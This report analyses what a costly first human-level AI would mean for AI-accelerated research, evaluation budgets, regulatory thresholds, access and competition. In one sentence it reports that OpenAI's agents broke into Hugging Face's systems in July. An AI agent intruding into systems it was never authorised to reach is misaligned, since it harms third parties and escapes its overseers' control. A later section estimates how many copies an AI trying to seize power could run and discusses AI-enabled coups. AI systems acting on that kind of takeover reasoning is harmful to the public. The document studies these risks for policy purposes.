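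OpenAI has published one piece of indirect evidence that its researchers are short of computing power rather than ideas. On 7 August 2026 it restricted research on its Astra models for security reasons. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that, in the reinforcement-learning work it analysed, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell 59.2% in the following week, while those allocated to other models rose 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. Researchers found other uses for most of the chips within a week.

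### What AI has contributed to AI research so far

Most of the figures come from the companies that build the models, and outsiders cannot check them.

In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and test improvements to programs, had made a heavily used part of the code for its Gemini models 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1% (quoted in METR's *Q*, 2026). That code therefore took up only about 5% of training time, so even making it instantaneous would have cut training time by only about 5%.

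OpenAI reported a larger gain in 2026. Its GPT-5.6 Sol model launched and monitored the training of the small guessing model used in speculative decoding, and the result made token generation over 15% more efficient. A gain of that size would save a laboratory about $2.6 billion a year if its whole $20 billion serving bill went on generating tokens. The 10% cut in the opening example is therefore realistic, but OpenAI's gain did not require human-level AI, and people may deserve much of the credit for it.

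Anthropic tests each new model by asking it to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how much room the starting code leaves for improvement and does not represent a real-world gain. The comparison between models is more informative. The test is also small, and runs on ordinary processors rather than AI chips, according to Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*.

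Anthropic also reports a project in which the human-cost ratio would have been misleading. Two researchers spent about a week on an open problem in AI safety, having a weaker model supervise a stronger one, and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. Claude agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. At $150 an hour, the researchers' week would have cost about $12,000, so the agents closed about four times as much of the gap for about 50% more money. People chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

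Measures of everyday work have risen quickly but are harder to interpret. Anthropic says its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. According to METR's Chinese-language list of research notes (*研究笔记*), Thomas Kwa of METR argues that under standard economic assumptions the eightfold rise in code implies a more than twofold gain for individual researchers.

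By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. Yet over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. Experiments per researcher reached a record, but OpenAI notes that its supply of computing had also grown a lot.

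Judgment about what to try next is the main thing people still contribute. For 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, Anthropic had Claude suggest a next step from the same position. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

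If these gains were speeding up research as a whole, progress should be accelerating. METR looked for this in seven public records of optimisation, including the NanoGPT contest, the chess program Stockfish and a prize for compressing text. It found no clear acceleration by August 2026, but discoveries of security flaws had risen sharply. Companies may be keeping their best methods secret, so gains inside laboratories could be missing from the public record. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, but attributed it to reasoning models, which gain much of their ability by using more inference.

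### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues combined published estimates to test whether AI progress could now sustain its own acceleration. Their loop runs through smarter models instead of cheaper copies, and it speeds up on its own if

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The two threefold yearly increases imply a return to research of about 1. The estimate measures capability with Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, on which tripling efficiency adds about seven points. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point must therefore raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

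The actual gain appears smaller. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI now makes researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated, their productivity has risen about 9% per point, a little over half of what the loop needs. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, but they think the gain per point is rising.

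A loop below the threshold can still amplify the effect of an outside push, such as hiring more researchers. If a 10% improvement leads to another 5.6%, which leads to about 3.1% and so on, the total is about 23%, more than double the initial improvement. With a twofold gain in productivity instead of a fourfold one, the total would be only about 40% larger than the initial improvement.

The result also depends on uncertain figures. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, that efficiency rises tenfold a year, counting every stage of training. If so, and if research inputs still grow threefold a year, the threshold falls to about 7% a point, below the 9% estimate. But OpenAI says the share of its research computing used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are now growing faster than threefold a year, the return to research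 is lower and the threshold higher. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), who co-wrote the paper, call the calibration "very loose" in a note on an earlier version and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Their measure of efficiency also covers training a model, not running it. It still gives some indication of the affordability gap, since better training methods often allow smaller models, which are cheaper to run. But a laboratory could make training much cheaper without shortening long reasoning.

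Diminishing returns are the main reason to doubt that the loop will get much stronger. Several observers, including Greenblatt and the mathematician Terence Tao, have noted that agents mostly pick low-hanging fruit. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) turns this observation into a model, which METR uses to explain its NanoGPT results. By definition, a human-level AI could find the harder improvements that people find, so it should do better than those agents.

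### What this implies if copies cost 10 or 100 times a researcher's wage

The copies' effect on the affordability gap depends on how much labour they add to existing research. A laboratory that spends as much on copies as on its whole research staff adds 10% to its research labour if the human-cost ratio is 10, and 1% if the ratio is 100. The feedback loop is therefore weakest when the system is most expensive, and it strengthens as ordinary progress lowers the cost.

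Suppose costs would fall by a factor of f a year with human researchers alone, and that extra labour speeds up the fall in proportion. If the laboratory spends k times its research payroll on copies, the gap becomes

affordability gap in years = ln((R + k) / (1 + k)) / ln(f)

where R is the starting human-cost ratio. Without any copies, k is 0 and this is the earlier formula.

The table uses a fivefold yearly fall, the low end of Epoch AI's range. In the rows with limited experiments, the speed of progress rises only with the cube root of research labour. This follows if the number of experiments does not grow with the number of copies, and if labour accounts for a third of the cost of developing a model, as one estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues suggests.

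| Starting human-cost ratio | No copies | Copies cost as much as the research staff | Copies cost ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, unlimited experiments | 1.4 years | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 10, limited experiments | 1.4 years | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 100, unlimited experiments | 2.9 years | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 100, limited experiments | 2.9 years | 2.7 | 2.2 |

If experiments are limited, spending as much on AI copies as on staff shortens the gap by only about two months from either starting point. Spending ten times the payroll shortens it by six to eight months. Some researchers already use AI on roughly that scale. OpenAI says its median researcher uses more than $600 of inference a day at list prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. An engineer paid $120 an hour earns $960 in an eight-hour day, so the heaviest users' inference costs about seven times an engineer's pay.

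The savings in the table are probably too high for two reasons. Part of the ordinary fall in cost comes from cheaper chips and competition, which extra researchers at one laboratory would not speed up. The ordinary rate may already include help from weaker AI, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's work on serving software. A laboratory would keep using these cheaper models wherever they could do the job, and use its costly human-level AI only for the rest.

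## Whether a costly period would give time for safety work and regulation

Ord argued in his essay for Forethought that if human-level AI were too expensive for most employers at first, researchers and governments could examine it before it changed the economy. Safety researchers could study the system, and someone could demonstrate it to world leaders. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that if the system cost $1 million an hour, a six-hour demonstration to the United Nations General Assembly would cost $6 million, which he thought could be worth paying. A system that cost ten cents an hour would start replacing workers as soon as its developer released it. The price of an expensive system might halve every few months, and new groups of users would adopt it each time.

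The argument depends on four conditions:

1. Someone recognises that the system is human-level while it is still expensive.
2. People outside the company can examine it.
3. The expensive period lasts long enough for research or new rules.
4. Companies or governments act on what they learn.

It also assumes that a high price would limit dangerous uses as well as ordinary ones, and that competitors would not rush to end the period.

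### Recognising an expensive capability

Evaluators see only what a model can do within the budget of their test. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes hacking tests, published in March 2026, in which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) raised the limit on each attempt from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only at the higher limit. Each doubling of the limit added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

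The effect is larger for newer models. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that with 2.5 million tokens per task, leading models succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take a person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, they succeed as often at tasks that take about 14 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that larger budgets also raised scores in mathematics and software, but that every model levelled off within the usual budget on a set of medical questions. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work.

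Evaluators may not know when to stop a test. METR (2026) points out that a model's best score is not well defined if its performance never levels off. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, the most AISI allowed.

Government evaluators could afford these tests at 2026 prices. AISI's runs in March cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. The expense comes from running many tasks many times. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the AI company Hugging Face's website, describes a project that spent about $40,000 running nine models through nine benchmarks once. Running them all eight times would cost about $320,000. The article argues that universities, safety institutes and journalists now run out of money before technical means.

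Testing would be far more expensive if the AI cost more than people. Suppose an evaluator runs the AI five times on each of 100 tasks that take a person eight hours, for a total of 4,000 hours of human work. At $120 an hour, the test costs $480,000. At $5,200 an hour, the price that Ord's 0.7 rule implies if inference supplies all the remaining progress, it costs $20.8 million. In AISI's data, the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a person needs, which supports estimating the cost from human hours.

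Public leaderboards have much smaller budgets. ARC Prize limits its evaluations to a single run of at most $10,000, which would buy less than two hours of work at $5,200 an hour. The foundation has exceeded this limit for important models, and the GPT-6 Astra runs described earlier cost between $17,332 and $49,791. But its ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, so a reader who looked only there could miss the most capable system.

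A developer could still announce the capability. OpenAI asked for the costly o3 test on ARC-AGI-1 and publicised the result. Companies gain customers and investors from such announcements, but they have less reason to publicise a capability that is dangerous or that they want to use privately.

### Access for outside examiners

Ord worries that a company could keep its most expensive settings for internal use. He told 80,000 Hours that a system could then pass through the human range of ability without anyone outside the company knowing. In his revised essay, he adds that the EU's rules for the largest models apply only when a company places a model on the European market. He recommends requiring companies to disclose what their systems can do now and how they plan to improve them in the near term.

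Outsiders had more access to AI models in 2026 than when he wrote. Anthropic gave AISI two successive versions of Mythos Preview to test. McFadyen and colleagues report that the newer one was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. The European Commission gained enforcement powers on 2 August. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

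The Commission has few people to use these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Arabic-language news site Arab48 reported that in October the Commission was reviewing answers from more than 30 companies to requests for information about their safety and security measures, but that the requests did not mean it had found any breach. Even with full access to an expensive system, the unit would need the money to run it.

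### How much of the gap researchers could use

A system that starts at 43 times a person's cost would match that cost in about 2.3 years if its costs fell fivefold a year, or 1.6 years if they fell tenfold. One that starts at five times a person's cost would take a year or less. These periods could be some months shorter if the laboratory used the system for its own research.

Safety researchers could use only part of the gap, because at first they could not afford enough runs. An evaluator with a budget of B dollars for a test that covers N hours of human work can begin when the price falls to B / N. If the price starts above that, the time left before parity is

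time left in years = ln((B / N) / w) / ln(f)

where w is the hourly wage and f the yearly fall in cost. The starting price does not appear in the formula, so a more expensive system would delay the research without giving the evaluator more time to complete it. For the 4,000-hour test and a wage of $120:

| Evaluator's budget | Price at which it can begin | Time left if costs fall fivefold a year | Tenfold |
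|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $125 an hour | 1 week | 1 week |
| $1 million | $250 | 5 months | 4 months |
| $10 million | $2,500 | 23 months | 16 months |

A government that wants to use an expensive period for safety work and regulation has to fund that work early. A state can easily afford ten million dollars, which is a large sum for a university.

The researchers' findings may also not apply to the system that people eventually use. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ord, noted that the further ahead a demonstration is meant to show, the more likely it is that the design of AI systems will have changed. The design of o3 changed within four months, so a safety study of the version that ARC Prize tested might not have applied to the product. Research on general questions, such as whether a very capable system hides its intentions, would probably stay useful longer than measurements of one model.

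New laws take longer than research. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, the duties for providers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission could fine those providers only from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus amendment has moved the duties for many high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). If the costly period lasted one or two years, governments could use powers they already had, but they probably couldn't write a comparable law and start enforcing it.

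### Harms that need only a few runs

Wiblin suggested that a high price would also protect against an AI that tried to seize power, since the world would not have enough computing power to run all the copies it needed. The earlier estimates support this for extreme prices. If each copy needed 10,000 times the inference in the basic example, all the AI chips in the world in January 2026 could run only about 14,000 copies.

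A state or a well-funded group that wants to do harm may not need many copies. Ord gives the example of someone seeking information for making chemical or biological weapons, who needs excellent performance on only a few tasks. A thousandfold increase in cost would rule out use by most businesses, but it might add little to the budget of such a project. Spending heavily on inference would also give the group more models to choose from, because it could raise a weaker model to the necessary level. For this reason, McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing models at high budgets, to see what well-resourced actors could achieve, and at low budgets, to see what everyone else could.

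The price of running AI offers little protection against hacking even now. One of AISI's simulated attacks would take an expert about 20 hours, or $2,400 at $120 an hour. AISI found that no model could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens, which would cost about $36 at the highest rate AISI reported in March. If the models that succeeded cost ten times as much per token, the attack would still cost only $360, not counting failed attempts. AISI cautions that its simulated networks lack some of the defences of real ones. But a cheap attack on a weak network is already possible, so a costly period could protect only against abilities that AI does not yet have.

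### Competitors and the length of the period

A demonstration that convinced world leaders would also convince rival companies that the capability was within reach. After OpenAI demonstrated o3 on ARC-AGI-1, Google matched the result of o3's cheaper run for far less money within eleven months. Ord expects inference scaling to leave more room for smaller companies, since they would pay less before their first sale. That would increase competition when safety researchers would want less of it.

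An expensive first human-level AI would probably also encourage others to spend more. A company that fell behind could use its rival's result to justify buying more chips, and a government could see it as a reason to fund its own developers. But an expensive system would earn less money at first, so its owner would have less profit to reinvest. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

### What companies did with the time they took in 2026

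AI companies slowed some of their work in 2026 for safety reasons, not because their models were too expensive, so the episode only partly tests Ord's argument. It can show what companies do with extra time, but not how they would behave if customers could not afford the product.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face. When OpenAI restricted research on its Astra models in August, its researchers soon moved most of the freed chips to other models. OpenAI's figures show that the restriction hardly reduced the company's total research, but not how much of the work on other models concerned safety. By November, OpenAI had announced GPT-6.2, so the restriction did not hold back new models for long.

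Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted companies to slow down together. On 12 September he called for outside evaluators and an antitrust waiver that would let companies coordinate on safety, according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin adds that Europe had emphasized antitrust law in August 2025.

People acted within about two months of a serious incident. An expensive AI that had harmed nobody might cause less alarm. But a period of high costs would have one advantage over a voluntary pause, because a company could not end it simply by deciding to resume.

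### Rules based on training computing

Inference scaling also makes the computing used in training a less reliable guide to a model's capability, which weakens a common method of deciding which models to regulate. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then test the model for weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and adds a revenue threshold for some duties.

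Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU threshold. With 10,000 times more inference, it might perform like a model trained with 10²⁷ operations. His 0.7 rule gives a slightly lower figure, about 6 × 10²⁶, which is still 60 times the threshold. By the same rule, the small model needs only about 27 times more inference to match one trained at the threshold.

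Regulators could not easily fix this by adding inference to the total. In a piece published by Forethought, Ord explains that the thresholds regulate a dangerous object, whereas a limit on inference would regulate how people use it. A single heavy use would also be hard to detect. If someone gave a model of GPT-4's size a million times the computing used for an ordinary 1,000-token answer, it would produce a billion tokens, about a ten-thousandth of the number in its training text. On the earlier assumptions about chips and rents, this would cost only about $2,300.

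The threat is smaller than the example suggests, because the gains from more inference often level off. GPT-5 made little further progress on FrontierMath after a few dozen attempts per problem. The first human-level AI would probably exceed the threshold anyway, since by Ord's figure xAI used about 10²⁶ operations on Grok 4's post-training alone. The rules are more likely to fail to cover a smaller model that somebody later runs at great expense to reach the same level.

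Ord discusses several repairs:

- **A second, lower threshold.** The rules would cover models above 10²⁶ operations, and also models above 10²⁴ whose developers had trained them to make use of heavy inference. Most new models now reason at length, so the lower threshold might cover a great many of them.
- **Thresholds for capability.** Regulators would test what a model can do with a large inference budget. The EU can already designate a model as a systemic risk on the basis of its capabilities, but SB 53 does not allow this in California. The tests would be expensive, for the reasons given above.
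- **Rules for companies instead of models.** These could cover systems that a developer uses only internally.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for developers already requires signatories to consider inference when they assess risk. Ord also changed his view of controls on chips. He told 80,000 Hours that rules requiring cloud providers to know their customers might still work, but a few months later he wrote that inference scaling would probably make them less effective, because companies can spread inference over many data centres.

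Most political pressure on the EU threshold has been to raise it. France and Germany wanted a higher figure to reduce the burden on their companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and giving companies a way to contest their classification. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, argued that training compute might quickly become a poor proxy for risk. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ operations would spare regulators from overseeing many ordinary models but would also exempt some powerful ones. A model trained with just under that amount, run with 100 times more inference, could match one trained with more than 2 × 10²⁷.

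The Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold without a new law. It planned to brief member states in September 2025 but had not committed to an update by April 2026, although tens of models seemed likely to pass the threshold within months, according to Bertuzzi's (2026) *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. Those seven months are about as long as a system that starts at five times a person's cost would take to match that cost if it became ten times cheaper each year. The Omnibus, which took effect in July, left the systemic-risk duties for the largest models on their original timetable, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*.

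## Who would have access while human-level AI is costly

If human-level AI cost $5,200 for each hour of human work, as in Ord's inference-only case, very few people could afford it. Access to the best AI used to be much more equal. Ord told 80,000 Hours that for a time anyone could use the world's leading system for $20 a month, and he compared this with Andy Warhol's remark that no amount of money can buy a better Coca-Cola than the one everybody else drinks.

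Ord thinks that era is over because inference scaling lets customers pay for a better answer to the same question. A larger training run improves the answers every user gets, whereas extra inference improves only the answers it is used for. Two customers with the same model could therefore get very different results if only one could afford the extra computing.

### What more money bought in late 2026

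The price of OpenAI's best service rose tenfold when the company added a $200 plan alongside its $20 one. Ord says rising inference costs meant OpenAI could not offer that much computing at the old price. By autumn 2026 it also had a $500 plan. The prices below come from OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, and most of the usage figures come from Finance.ua's Russian-language article *OpenAI запускает новый тарифный план за $500*.

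| Plan | Price per month | Usage of the work and coding tools, relative to Plus | What the plan adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plus | $20 | 1 | GPT-6 Astra in those tools |
| Pro 100 | $100 | Less than 10 | Astra for hard questions in ordinary chat |
| Pro 200 | $200 | 10 (20 until late October) | More usage |
| Pro 500 | $500 | 25 | A mode up to eight times faster |

Below these plans, the software company Lindy lists only OpenAI's small Luna models for free users and for subscribers to the $8 Go plan.

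Warhol's comparison still partly holds, since $20 buys some use of Astra. Richer customers get more of it, get it faster and can use it in chat for their hardest questions. Heavy users have also lost their discount. Pro 200 used to give 20 times as much usage as Plus for ten times the price, but Plus, Pro 200 and Pro 500 now all give the same usage per dollar. This would make sense if heavy users are expensive to serve, although OpenAI attributes the lower allowance to its more efficient models.

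None of these plans would buy much work at the prices a costly human-level AI might have. At $5,200 an hour, $500 would buy the equivalent of less than six minutes of human work, or two and a half hours at $200 an hour.

### Firms, states and the laboratory itself

Firms can already give their staff far more AI than most individuals can afford. Epoch AI cites reports that Apple allows some of its software engineers up to $300 of tokens a day. Over 21 working days, that limit comes to $6,300, more than 12 times the price of the Pro 500 plan.

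A state could spend more than most firms on a few important tasks. Ord suggests that the government of the developer's home country might want to use a costly system privately. Customers elsewhere may have to wait even if they can pay. Constantin (2026) reports in *A new renaissance of creativity* that OpenAI's new always-on agents would not at first be available to Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

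A developer can use its own system for what it costs to run, while customers pay a higher price. At Anthropic's margin in the first half of 2026, a dollar bought almost seven times as much use inside the company as outside it. The developer can also use a system before it goes on sale, as OpenAI did when it produced hundreds of mathematical results with an unreleased model.

Ord worries more about AI companies' private use of their own models than about unequal access on the open market. A company might run its best model with a million times the usual inference on work that matters to it. When the leading system cost $20, outsiders could assume that the companies' own staff had the same system, or a better one that would go on sale within months. If the most expensive settings never go on sale, the public may not know that a human-level system exists.

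Whether a company sells those settings will depend partly on demand. Suppose 10 million people pay $20 a month, which brings in $200 million. If one in twenty of them would pay for a $200 plan, and one in twenty of those for a $2,000 plan, the two higher plans would bring in $100 million and $50 million. If one in five moved up each time, they would bring in $400 million and $800 million. Ord does not know which pattern will hold. In the first case, a company would have little commercial reason to offer its most expensive system to the public.

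### Whether exclusive access could help a small group seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could make it easier for a few people to take control of a country. Seizing power has always required soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. An AI that could do their work would remove that check. If a few company executives or government officials had the only such system, they could use it for weapons design, hacking, planning and persuasion, while their opponents had only human labour and weaker AI.

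A high running cost makes exclusive access more likely, because few others could afford the system. But it limits how much work the group with access could get done. Suppose a company has a million H100-equivalent chips and each copy of the AI costs $1,200 an hour to run, ten times the pay of an engineer earning $120 an hour. Under the earlier assumptions about chips, the company could run about 2,100 copies, which would work as many hours as 8,800 full-time employees. That would be enough for a large hacking campaign but far too few to replace an army or a civil service.

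Davidson described a future in which training costs so much that only a handful of companies can compete, or perhaps only one willing to spend $10 trillion. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Rob Wiblin said he thought inference scaling made this a bit less likely, and Ord agreed.

The protection would weaken as the system became cheaper. If the cost per copy fell 100-fold, the same chips could run 210,000 copies, equivalent to about 880,000 full-time employees. The danger would then depend on whether rivals had a similar system. Even a few copies might be dangerous if the AI were much better than people at something decisive, such as breaking into military networks. Wiblin also thought early access to superhuman advice could let people in companies or government outwit everyone else.

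### Stolen and openly released models

When a model is cheap to run, most of its value lies in its weights, the numbers that training produces. Someone who steals them avoids the cost of training. Ord points out that this advantage shrinks when a model needs more inference, because the thief still has to pay for every use.

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train, and a thief wants ten million hours of work from it.

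| Cost of running the model per hour of work | Running cost for ten million hours | Share of the total cost that theft avoids |
|---|---|---|
| $0.26 | $2.6 million | 99.7% |
| $260 | $2.6 billion | 28% |

The share of the cost that theft avoids depends on how much work the thief wants. Someone who needed only 10,000 hours for a weapons project would pay $2.6 million to run the costlier model, and theft would still avoid almost the whole cost. For this reason, Ord expects inference scaling to reduce the value of protecting weights in general, but not necessarily the risk from people who want help with a few dangerous tasks. He wrote in his essay for Forethought that inference scaling would reduce the value of securing weights, but in his October 2025 revision he wrote that it would do so only "somewhat".

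The same reasoning applies to open-weight models, which Ord describes as "bring your own compute". Free access to the weights is worth a lot when training accounts for most of the total cost, and much less when running the model does. An open model that is expensive to run would therefore be less useful to ordinary people, but organisations with many chips could still use heavy inference to make it more capable. Ord notes that some of these organisations could have trained a model of their own.

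Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If that held for human-level AI, the first developer would have exclusive access only briefly, and many companies could then run the open model and compete on price. The model would still be expensive, however. If costs fell tenfold a year, a system that started at ten times a person's cost would still cost about five times as much as a person after four months. The estimate also doesn't cover systems that a company keeps to itself. If a laboratory used its system privately for six months before releasing it, an open equivalent would arrive about ten months after the laboratory began using it.

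### Room for smaller companies

A company that sells ordinary software pays once to develop it and then almost nothing for each extra copy. The company with the most customers can therefore charge the least, which tends to leave only a few sellers. Ord compares costly AI to hammers, because a manufacturer has to pay for the materials and labour in each one.

Suppose two companies each spend $1 billion on training. One sells a billion tasks and the other sells 100 million. If a task costs 10 cents to run, the average cost per task is $1.10 for the large company and $10.10 for the small one, which could not compete. If a task costs $100 to run, the averages are $101 and $110, so the small company's is only 9% higher.

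Wiblin inferred that more of the profit would then go to chipmakers, because many developers would be selling similar models. That had not happened by 2026, at least at Anthropic, which had a wide margin. High running costs would also favour companies that already have chips. *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts of computing in 2025 and has agreements or plans with three chip companies for at least 26 gigawatts more. A small company might raise enough money to train a model but be unable to get enough chips to serve it.

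### Limits set by price, capacity and safety

A company can also restrict access because it is short of chips or because it thinks a model is dangerous. These limits differ in who gets access and how long they last.

On 10 September 2026, OpenAI stopped selling its $200 plan because it did not have enough chips to meet demand for Astra. Existing subscribers kept their access. OpenAI's head of product said that this plan put the most strain on its systems. The company began selling it again almost three weeks later, with half the usage. If human-level AI were scarce, its developer might also choose among customers instead of raising the price until demand fell.

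Anthropic's Mythos models are the clearest case of access being limited for safety. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 together at the same price, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. It said Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity abilities of any model in the world, and released it only to selected users, with the US government's involvement. Running costs cannot explain this restriction, since the public model had the same price. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), anyone could use the later Fable 5.1, but Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences.

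OpenAI first released Astra to a small group of organisations, which Osmonbekov says gave the company time to add computing capacity. It then sold Astra on its paid plans, but Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. Customers could therefore pay for more use of Astra, but payment alone would not give them its full cyber abilities.

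Falling costs would remove the limits that price puts on access. Anthropic charged less than half as much for Mythos 5 as for its predecessor, Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a further price cut for its public model, from $10 and $50 to $8 and $40. Lower costs would not end restrictions imposed for safety, and might strengthen the case for them, because more people could afford to misuse the model. Anthropic planned to give more people access to Mythos 5 through a "trusted access program", in which the company would decide whom to trust.

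Safety restrictions also create the kind of exclusive access that worries Davidson and his co-authors, even if there are good reasons for the restrictions. Anthropic says the restricted models have helped defenders secure critical software. That benefit depends on defenders having the models before attackers do.

### Proposals for wider access

One proposal is for governments to provide computing. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which serves researchers, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly as powerful as an H100. If human-level AI cost ten times as much as an engineer, the whole supercomputer could run about 11 copies, compared with 2,100 on the company's million chips. Eleven copies could support some safety tests, but not general access for a country's universities.

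Another idea is to give everyone an equal share. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested in 2024 that people might one day receive "universal basic compute" instead of a basic income. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's newest chips at the end of 2025 could produce between 150,000 and 7 million Kimi K2.6 tokens a month for each person on earth. At the earlier allowance of 36,000 tokens for an hour of human work, each person would get between 4 and 190 hours of work a month. If the AI needed 455 times as many tokens, which made it as expensive as an engineer in the earlier example, each person would get between half a minute and 26 minutes.

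Governments could instead require developers to reserve some capacity for users such as courts, legislatures, hospitals and safety researchers. Reserving 5% of a million chips would cost about $1.1 billion a year at $2.50 per chip-hour, and those 50,000 chips would run about 100 copies if each copy cost ten times as much as an engineer. That is too few for a public service but enough to let a legislature check what a company or a ministry tells it about the system. Waiting a year would buy five to ten times as much work for the same money if costs fell at Epoch AI's rates, but it would leave the developer and its richest customers with exclusive use of the system during the year when it gave them the greatest advantage.
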